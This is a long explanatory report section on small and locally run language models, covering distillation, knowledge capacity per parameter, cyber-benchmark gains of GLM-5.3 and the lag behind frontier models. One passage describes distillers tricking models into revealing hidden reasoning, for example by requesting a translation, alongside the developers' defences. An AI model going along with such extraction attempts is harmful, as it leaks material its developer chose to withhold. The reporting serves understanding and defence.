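Small models have improved since R1. In the previous section's tests, the uncompressed Qwen3 8B, also from 2025, did about as well in competition mathematics as the 32B student, though the problems may have been different. Qwen3.8 27B scored 74 percent on mixed questions, but the tests used for it and the other 2026 models in that section were too different from DeepSeek's to measure the progress since R1.

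### When a better teacher stops helping

A natural guess is that the best teacher is always the strongest one available. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, using matched probabilities from the start of training, and found otherwise. Their scaling law has the form

student's loss = teacher's loss + G × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N is the student's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The second term measures how far the student falls short of imitating the teacher, and it shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains for longer. G grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could have achieved by ordinary training. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Past a certain point, the second term rises more than the first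 falls, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. In the later experiments, the teacher's size affected the student only by changing the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as hard to imitate as a large one.

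Distillation also speeds up a small model's training without raising the limit on what the model can learn. With enough text and computing, ordinary training always caught up, though it needed more of both when the student was larger. If a developer has no teacher and wants only one model, training a teacher first wastes computing. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will have other uses, as is usually the case for a company that sells a large model and also wants to offer small ones.

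These results are about predicting ordinary English web text, so they don't directly apply to the R1 students, which learned a way of solving problems from the teacher's worked answers. Giving a small model more practice of its own did not bring it up to the students' level, at least at the scale DeepSeek tried. But neither study suggests that a teacher lets a small model hold more than its weights can store.

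### More ability from the same weights

A model can also improve a lot without changing size, as GLM-5.3 did through post-training alone. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, compares the model with GLM-5.2.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known security flaws (percent) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench: developing attacks on real flaws (percent) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |
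| DeepSWE: software engineering (percent) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools: expert questions (percent) | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2: professional work (rating) | 1508 | 1769 |

Anyone who had bought a machine to run GLM-5.2 could download a model that was more than twice as good at developing attacks, without buying more hardware.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company's claim that the cyber capability is "emergent" and developed faster than expected therefore needs some qualification. In a blog post quoted by Constellation Research, Z.ai also describes moving its training tasks more generally from coding exercises toward "real units of expert work".

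The weights need no extra memory, but Z.ai obtained the scores under generous conditions. It ran the tests at the highest reasoning setting, some with contexts of up to a million tokens, which need a large key-value cache. For ExploitGym, it also adjusted the time limits as if GLM-5.3 produced 115 tokens a second. A 512 GB Mac Studio running the model's 40 billion active parameters at 4 bits could produce at most about 60, so the same work would take about twice as long.

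### Is it ability or imitation?

Distilled students seem to learn some of the teacher's underlying skill, although sceptics argue that they pick up little beyond its manner and the answers to popular benchmarks. The best check is to test a model on problems published after its training. R1 itself solved 80 percent of the AIME problems from 2024 and 75 percent of those from 2025, while a 7B model that DeepSeek-AI trained with reinforcement learning fell from 22 to 18 percent. DeepSeek-AI gives no such comparison for the distilled students, but it tested them on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025, most of which are too recent to have been in the students' original training data. Programs have to pass tests to count as correct, so copying the teacher's style is not enough. The 32B student scored 57 percent on these problems, and GPT-4o scored 33 percent.

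The students learned only a narrow range of skills, though. The 1.5B student beat GPT-4o on two sets of mathematics problems, but it scored 17 percent in programming and 34 percent on the science questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. A small model with a high score in mathematics may be weak at everything else.

GLM-5.3 also trails the best closed models on newer and harder tests. On version 2.1 of Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Z.ai reports 88.2 percent, within a point of the best model it lists. On version 3.0, GLM-5.3 scored 28.3 and the best model 34.6. It came first on CyberGym, but on ExploitBench it scored 54.4 and the leader 78.0. Even first place on CyberGym is weak evidence that a model can discover new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that the paper introducing the benchmark reports 759 crashes, which yielded only 9 confirmed unknown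 vulnerabilities after human review.

Overfitting to benchmarks can't explain all of GLM-5.3's gains, however. In the GDPval comparison, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran itself, GLM-5.3 gained 261 points and finished ahead of every other model on Z.ai's list. A later section covers independent tests of its hacking ability.

### The dispute over distilling closed models

If a student model can learn from text alone, anyone with an account can use a closed model as its teacher. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this to its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic calls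 distillation in general "widely used and legitimate", but it objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms. It also argues that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the safeguards against misuse.

By September, Anthropic had widened its accusations to seven developers, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). US agencies accused six Chinese firms in the same month. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports. But at the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to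 Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

China's government rejects these accusations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce says they lack evidence and apply a double standard, since American companies distil Chinese models too. The ministry also argues that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly to be copies. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that in September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used around the world and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted.

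The ministry is right that American companies train models on other companies' outputs. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* mentions that the American developer Thinking Machines used outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train a model. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so nobody needs a false account to use it. The argument from speed is weaker. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. That claim, like the attributions, rests on company logs that outsiders can't inspect.

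It is harder to tell how much the practice has helped Chinese developers. Anthropic writes that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that the concerns are largely overblown, because distillation is only a small part of training. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the benefits "very jagged", with very large gains for a skill the developer has no training pipeline for, and often just cleaner data otherwise. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples give a rough basis for comparison. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are 16 times as many, easily enough to matter if even a tenth were usable, while the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth as many. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that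 ByteDance banned the distillation of rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, which suggests that the company thought the benefit was real.

### Can closed developers prevent it?

Their main defence is to hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer and show users only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment that tested this defence. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. With summarised reasoning, it scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the full reasoning lowered the score by 8.6 percentage points, but the student still learned a great deal.

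Distillers have tried to trick models into revealing the hidden text, such as by asking for a translation of it. In OpenAI's own tests, these attempts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. The methods include classifiers that block extraction attempts, a rule that new accounts can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts and, according to 许, turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

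Both companies are evaluating their own defences, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. The defences also have drawbacks for honest users. O'Shei objects that people who run agents need to see the reasoning to notice when something is going wrong. And no developer can withhold the answers, because customers pay for them.

For models that run at home, the defences matter less than the dispute suggests. Someone training a 30B student no longer needs Claude or GPT as the teacher, because GLM-5.3 is free to download and whoever runs it can record all of its reasoning and every probability it computes. Closed developers may be able to slow the makers of the largest open-weight models, but they cannot stop others from distilling those models into smaller ones after release.

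## Is there a limit to what a gigabyte of weights can hold?

Post-training made GLM-5.3 far better than GLM-5.2 without adding any weights, and nobody knows how far skills can improve in a model of fixed size. A skill like multiplication needs only one method for every pair of numbers, but no method can work out a fact like the year a particular museum opened, so some of the model's weights have to store it. Researchers have measured how many bits of factual information a model can store per parameter, which is called its knowledge capacity.

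### Counting facts in bits

One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one city out of 200 takes log2(200), or 7.6 bits. Nobody can say how many bits of fact a web page contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up the facts themselves. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The number of possible combinations determines how much information each life contains:

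log2(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) = 47.6 bits

They turned these lives into short biographies in varied English sentences and trained small models on nothing else. Then they checked what probability each model gave to the right answers:

bits learned = log2(model's probability for the right answer ÷ probability of a lucky guess)

A model that is certain of a person's correct birth city has learned 7.6 bits. If it gives that city a probability of one half, it has learned 6.6 bits, and if the probability is 1 in 200, it has learned nothing. The capacity is the total number of bits learned about all the people, including a few for each name, divided by the number of parameters.

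When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. This held for deep and shallow models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, and none exceeded 2.3 bits. A mixture of 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less per parameter, although it used less than 9 percent of its weights for any one token. After some training on questions about half of the people, the models could also use the stored facts to answer questions about the other half.

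Models trained on ordinary web text probably hold less than 2 bits per parameter, because many facts in it appear rarely and are mixed with less useful text. When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, models stored 1 bit per parameter instead of 2. When seven eighths of the text was also about people who were rarely mentioned again, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, similar to a web address at the top of a page, reduced that loss to twofold.

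In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) arrived at a higher figure, 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string contains 704 bits and has no pattern to learn. They enlarged the dataset until the amount a model memorised stopped growing.

The two experiments count different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit by which the model predicts its training strings better than chance, and the model has nothing else to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also need weights for English sentences and for linking each name to its attributes. The amount of training also differed. In the random-string experiment, a model of 7 million parameters trained more than 50,000 times on a dataset just large enough to fill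 it. The number also depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. For questions about the world, 2 bits per parameter is the better guide, because it measures facts that a user can retrieve by asking.

### What fits in 20 GB

Allen-Zhu and Li also compressed their trained models with GPTQ. The models kept essentially all their facts at 8 bits per parameter, but at 4 bits their capacity fell to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

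| Weights that fill 20 GB | Bits of fact per parameter | Facts held |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion at 16 bits | 2 | 20 gigabits |
| 20 billion at 8 bits | 2 | 40 gigabits |
| 40 billion at 4 bits | 0.7 | 28 gigabits |

By this measure, 8 bits per weight makes the best use of memory, whereas benchmark scores usually favour 4. A likely reason is that the biographies filled the models to capacity, so any error in the weights erased some facts. Benchmarks depend more on skills and on common facts that appear many times in the training data.

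Forty gigabits is more than enough to hold the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate at less than 14 gigabits combined. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold that much in 7 GB at 8 bits per parameter.

The 4-bit result applies to models compressed after training. Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that training at low precision would do better. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested this in *Linger and Lose*. They trained models of 2.5 to 50 million parameters from scratch at five precisions. The lowest was ternary, where each weight takes one of three values (about 1.6 bits). The data contained 2.25 bits of fact per parameter, more than the models could hold. The table gives their results for the 25-million-parameter models, in bits of fact per parameter. The last column applies the best result in each row to 20 GB of weights, leaving out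 the scales.

| Precision | Compressed after training | Trained at this precision | Trained with a shorter final slowdown | Facts in 20 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | – | 1.72 | 1.64 | 17 gigabits |
| 8 bits | 1.71 | 1.59 | 1.68 | 34 gigabits |
| 4 bits | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 49 gigabits |
| 3 bits | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 48 gigabits |
| Ternary | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 42 gigabits |

Training at 4 bits would reverse the ranking and put 4 bits well ahead of 8. Below 4 bits, the extra parameters no longer make up for the capacity each one loses. But this extrapolates a very long way, from 25 million parameters to 40 billion. In a single run with the usual training schedule, a 4-bit model of 50 million parameters kept only about a third of the capacity of its 16-bit counterpart.

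The two studies also got different results for compression after training. With GPTQ at 4 bits, Paudel and Sheshappanavar's models kept 0.14 bits per parameter, a fifth of Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Part of the gap may be because Allen-Zhu and Li report the best result over many combinations of model and dataset, while every model in the later study was overloaded.

The "final slowdown" in the table refers to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually. The ternary models first learned many facts, then seemed to lose most of them while the rate stayed in a certain low range. Keeping the rate high for 90 percent of training and then lowering it quickly prevented most of this loss. The problem barely showed in the usual measure of a model's quality, which is how uncertain it is about the next token. At 25 million parameters,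 the ternary model was 1.6 times as uncertain as the 16-bit one, but its measured capacity was 11 times lower.

Some of that collapse may come from the formula used to measure knowledge. The models predicted names, birth days and birth years as well as before, but they became far too confident in wrong guesses about the birth month. The formula subtracts that error from everything else the models have learned. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models actually lost.

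### Words that a model can use but not define

The biography experiments used models of at most about 500 million parameters, trained only on invented facts. Most models that people download are larger and learned from ordinary text. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 downloadable models, with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, in the compressed formats popular with home users. For each of 429 rare English words, they asked every model to write sentences using the word and, separately, to define it.

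At about 2.6 bits per weight, the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20 to 67 percent of their correct definitions, but most still used the words fluently. Granite 4.0 H 1B included the requested word 91 percent of the time at 16 bits and 89 percent when compressed, but its share of correct definitions fell from 84 to 48 percent. At 16 bits it defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The compressed version could not define the word but used it in the phrase "we decided to take a dirge through Europe".

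Common words were affected less than rare ones, which would be expected if a small model stores rare knowledge with little redundancy. The pattern may not hold for facts about people and places. Singh and colleagues cite a study of models with 8 and 9 billion parameters in which accuracy fell more on questions about famous entities than on questions about obscure ones.

Larger models did much better. Most models with about 3 billion parameters or more lost no more than 14 percent of their definitions even at 2.6 bits, although Phi-4-mini lost 43 percent and three files stopped producing usable text. At the standard 4-bit setting, no model with at least 1 billion parameters lost a significant share. The 28-gigabit figure for a 4-bit model in 20 GB is therefore probably too low for the files people use. However, defining a word is an easier test than recalling a birth date, because a partial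 memory of the meaning may be enough.

### Have newer models packed in more facts?

If developers were finding better ways to store facts, a new model should know more than an old one of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) looked for such a trend with 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the founding years of obscure institutions and the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Among 93 open-weight models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters.

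Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual-knowledge scores at a fixed model size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise would have been 1.3 points a month if factual capacity per parameter had doubled every three and a half months, as an earlier study found for general capability. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test used for the DeepSeek-R1 students, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size.

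Li's first version had serious flaws. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They flagged 9 percent of the questions as ambiguous or wrong and found that the code scored answers differently from how the paper described. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of the largest closed models from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had produced the work in about four days and that it had been released too early, and later revised the scoring and removed faulty questions. The finding that facts per parameter had not risen held in every check Sturb and LawrenceC made and in Li's revised version.

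The flat trend shows that small models have become much better at reasoning without learning more rare facts. It does not prove that models are full, since developers choose what to train on and few customers would pay for a model that knows when obscure museums were founded. By Li's measure, GLM-5.3, which has 28 times the parameters of a typical 27B home model, should score about 23 percentage points higher on the questions.

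### A small model with a library

Li explains that the two trends differ because a skill is a procedure that applies to many cases, and better training can fit the same procedure into fewer weights. Better training can't do this for a fact such as a founding year, because general knowledge may narrow it to about 500 plausible years, but choosing among them still takes 9 bits. *HRM-Text* (2026) offers some support, reporting that a compact model did well on mathematics tests after training on only 40 billion distinct tokens, a tiny amount by current standards.

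However, reasoning can help a model recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared the same models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, using simple factual questions that need no logic. With reasoning on, the models recalled facts that they practically could not recall with it off. In Li's tests, reasoning added 2.3 points on average and nothing on the most obscure questions, so it seems to help a model retrieve only the facts it has already stored.

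The strongest objection to treating capacity as a barrier is that a small model can look up facts. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The collection can stay on a disk, where space is far cheaper than in memory. English Wikipedia's text is about 4.5 billion words, or roughly 30 GB, and a private user can search a copy offline.

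*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes the advantage of search mathematically. The chance of guessing missing information shrinks exponentially with the number of bits in it, while a single search can supply all of it. A blind guess at one of the 47.6-bit biographies in the biography experiment would succeed about once in 200 trillion attempts. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) found that even models trained intensively on a set of documents did substantially worse from memory than when given the right document.

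Several projects take this idea further, with a small reasoning core that leaves most facts to an outside store. *HRM-Text* proposes such a design but does not implement the store. In *Evolve* (2026), a local model with 2 to 7 billion parameters supplies language and logic, and a separate collection supplies the facts. *Co-LMLM* (2026) moves factual phrases into a searchable index as early as the first stage of training, and the model learns when to consult the index.

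Looking things up lengthens the text a model has to process, which slows the answer and takes up key-value cache. Simple searches also often fail when a question requires connecting facts from several places, which a model may do more easily when the knowledge is in its weights. A model also has to recognise that it needs to search. *Evolve* doesn't leave that choice to the model, because small models judge the limits of their own knowledge poorly. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) argues that packing more independent facts into the same memory makes the model's recall of each one less accurate, so an overloaded model may give a wrong answer in cases where having no answer would have prompted a search.

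### Facts and skill in dangerous tasks

Cyberattack seems to depend on skill more than the other dangerous abilities do. An attacker can often give the model the target program's code or let it probe the running system, and the manuals are usually public. GLM-5.3's score for developing attacks more than doubled without any added weights, which would be hard to explain if stored facts were the main constraint. Fraud by message also needs little stored knowledge, since the sender can supply details about the victim.

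Developing biological weapons probably depends more on facts, including the rare details scattered through specialist literature that small models lack most. But much of that literature is searchable, and laboratory work also requires practical judgement that neither documents nor a larger model necessarily provides. A later section covers the evaluations.

This division is rough, because it is based on what the tasks involve and not on a measurement of how many facts each one needs. Knowing an obscure protocol by heart can save an attacker hours of reading, and working out why an experiment failed takes reasoning as well as knowledge.

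Limited capacity also does not rule out expertise in a single subject. At 2 bits per parameter, a million records the size of the invented biographies would fill about 24 million parameters, less than a thousandth of a 27B model. Finding the right texts and repeating their contents often enough in training is harder than fitting the information into the model. Testing a small model without documents or further training can therefore underestimate what a determined user could do with it.

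## How far behind the frontier are models that run at home?

The best models that fit on a gaming graphics card score about as well on public tests as the best closed models did five to twelve months earlier. They are much further behind on newer tests with long tasks or obscure facts.

### The lag for a single gaming card

Epoch AI compared models that fit on Nvidia's top gaming card with the best models of any kind, using releases from 2023 to August 2025. To decide which models fit, it used a simple sum:

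memory needed = weights + key-value cache + overhead

It allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of a 4-bit file, plus 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GiB for the software. On these assumptions, the 24 GB RTX 4090 holds about 27 billion parameters and the 32 GB RTX 5090 about 40 billion. The cache allowance is generous, since the example model in the first section would need only 1 GiB for a text of that length at the same precision.

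Epoch AI then plotted the top scores in each group against release dates, fitted a straight line to each group, and took the average distance between the lines as the lag.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
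| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent.

The three shorter lags are not independent, because the Intelligence Index included both of the other tests. The lag was almost twice as long on LM Arena, which has no fixed list of questions to train on, though home models were gaining 125 points a year there and frontier models 80. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Compression would lengthen it a little more, since published scores usually come from uncompressed models.

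The next table extends the comparison to 2026 with three models from Alibaba. It is a rough calculation from published scores, not one by Epoch AI, and it compares individual pairs of models instead of trend lines.

| Home model | Score | Closed model that had already scored as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, February 2026 | 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | o3, April 2025 | 10 months or more |
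| Qwen3.6 27B, April 2026 | 46 on the Intelligence Index, version 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months or more |
| Qwen3.8 27B, August 2026 | 52 on the Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5 months or more |

The lags are minimums because an earlier closed model may have reached the same score. The comparison for Qwen3.6 27B uses *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, which lists only the top three closed models of January 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest score of the three, 48.

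The last row takes two steps. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model's score as 52, and the programmer Willison (2026) points out that this is one point below GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters. The first closed model to match GLM-5.2 was GPT-5.4, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

The two indexes differ by about five months, partly because they combine different tests. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the Qwen 3.5 model is 141 to 151, which extends from below Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to above GPT-5 (August 2025). Still, these results don't suggest that the lag has moved far from the original study's 6 to 12 months.

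### The lag for any downloadable model

The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier than those that run at home. Epoch AI puts their average lag at four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

This estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that every model has one capability number, C, and that every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. If guessing earns nothing, a model's expected score is

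score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Models far below that level all score near zero and models far above it all score near 100 percent, so each benchmark can only rank models whose capability is close to its difficulty. Fitting the formula to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models puts the models on one scale, even those never tested on the same benchmark. However, this reduces all of a model's abilities to a single number.

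For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model released so far and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule is lenient. If the open-weight model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months.

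Other estimates are similar. yaroslavvb compares each open model with the first closed model to score at least as high on the Intelligence Index. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, down from a peak of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each. In the reasoning era, an open-weight model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

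The four-month figure is the time until someone with enough hardware can download a model that matches a leading closed one. For GLM-5.2, that hardware is a 512 GB Mac Studio or a rented server. The gaming-card lag is the time until the same ability fits in 32 GB or less. The two studies cover different years and define catching up differently, so subtracting one published figure from the other would be misleading. On the Epoch Capabilities Index with the stricter rule, the comparable lags for early 2026 are six months for open-weight models of any size and at least ten months for the Qwen model, so fitting the ability onto a small machine took at least four months longer.

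Neither lag accounts for models that closed developers have trained but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so models that run at home can trail the strongest existing model by much longer than the published figures.

### Two years on a 128 GB laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the trend on fixed hardware by picking the best open-weight model for a 128 GB MacBook Pro at five dates. A model had to fit in memory at 4 bits per weight, or at a mix of 2 and 8 bits, and produce at least five tokens a second. The scores are from version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index.

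| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The Qwen model should have kept its place in March 2025 under the post's rule, because it scored higher than its replacement. Most of the rise came later, first with a mixture-of-experts model that was fast enough for a laptop and then with models trained to reason at length.

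The final score is for the uncompressed DeepSeek V4 Flash. The post estimates that 4-bit compression lowers a model's score by 1 to 3 points and that the 2-bit mix used here lowers it slightly more. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and takes 15 GB at 4 bits, so the two compressed models were probably about equal. In May 2026, using another 65 GB of memory gained an owner almost nothing, at least on this index.

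The post describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The arithmetic is right, but twice the score doesn't mean twice the ability. In the formula above, with a slope of 1, a model needs 0.81 more units of capability to go from 10 to 20 percent and 2.87 more to go from 47 to 94 percent. The score would also reach 102 after another year at the same pace, but the index effectively ends at 100.

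Scores also depend on which tests the index includes. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August 2026 but only 20 on version 5, released in October, with the same weights. Its score also fell from 87 percent of GLM-5.3's to 63 percent. Measuring the gap in months reduces this problem, because the lag depends mainly on which model scored higher and when.

### Why small models keep improving

Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest tried to measure the improvement per parameter. In 2024 they proposed what they call the densing law, which is about this ratio:

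density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters that a model built to a fixed reference recipe would need to get the same test scores. To estimate it, the researchers trained a series of small reference models. They fitted one curve for how the loss falls as the models grow and another for how test scores rise as the loss falls. They could then use the curves in reverse to estimate any other model's effective parameter count from its score. If a model with 3 billion parameters scores what the curves predict for 9 billion, its density, the ratio of effective to actual parameters, is 3.

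"Densing Law of LLMs" reports that the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every three and a half months. A model's density is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the number it actually has. At that pace, a model released a year later needs only about an eleventh as many parameters to reach the same scores. Scores rise slowly with size, so a model with twice the density of another the same size may score only a few points higher.

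That slow rise is also a weakness of the method, because a few points gained by tuning a model to the test can look like a large increase in effective size. The reference models are also far smaller than most of the models they are used to rate, so the method has to extrapolate the curves far beyond the data. And the law fails for rare facts. In Li's tests, described in the previous section, scores at a fixed size hardly rose.

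The result also depends heavily on which models are compared. Two months after GLM-5.2 was released, Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of it with a twenty-eighth of the parameters. Under the densing law, the number of parameters needed would fall by only about a third in that time. Part of the discrepancy is due to GLM-5.2 being a mixture of experts with only 40 billion active parameters.

Other researchers measure progress by the computing needed for training, which for a dense model is roughly

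computing = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Ho and colleagues estimate that developers need about six times less computing each year to train a model to the same capability. Earlier work, which covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, estimated a factor of about three. The newer estimate is very uncertain. When Ho and colleagues directly tracked the smallest amount of computing that had been enough to reach a given capability, it fell by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10.

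A developer can use the saving to make a model smaller or to train one of the same size on more text. They can also spend extra computing on training a small model so that it is cheaper to run afterwards. Parameter counts and training costs can therefore fall at different rates.

Two OpenAI models show that the training compute and the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance have both fallen. By Epoch AI's estimates, gpt-oss-20B, released in August 2025, was trained with 1/38 as much compute as GPT-4. It has about 22 billion parameters, compared with an unconfirmed 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. It scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, twice the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4. If gpt-oss-20B learned from larger models, its compute estimate leaves out the compute used to train them.

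Some newer designs save memory by reusing weights. Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines, has 26 billion parameters, and 12 of its 24 layers run three times for every token, which adds computing but no weights. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that the model matches Qwen3.8 27B on version 5 of the Intelligence Index with about 2.8 times less computing per task, even though it writes 38 percent more tokens.

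### Harder tests show a wider gap

If developers tune open-weight models to public benchmarks, the models should do worse when the questions are private. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that tests with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of it. The gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, but that open-weight model's weights were not yet available. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind.

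The table shows version 5 scores by memory budget. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B* (2026) gives the score for the smallest model. All the scores are for hosted models, so compressed copies would probably score slightly lower.

| Memory | Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 GB | MiniCPM5 15B | 7.5 GB at 4 bits | 11 |
| 24–32 GB | Qwen3.8 27B | 13.5 GB at 4 bits | 20 |
| 128 GB | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81 GB at about 2 bits, if it is as large as V4 Flash | 32 |
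| 512 GB | GLM-5.3 | 377 GB at 4 bits | 32 |
| Closed | Claude Haiku 5.5 | not published | 36 |
| Closed | Claude Opus 5.5 | not published | 58 |

In August, Qwen3.8 27B was 11 points behind the leading model, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored at 63. On version 5, it is 38 points behind the October leader. Converting these gaps into months would require version 5 scores for older closed models.

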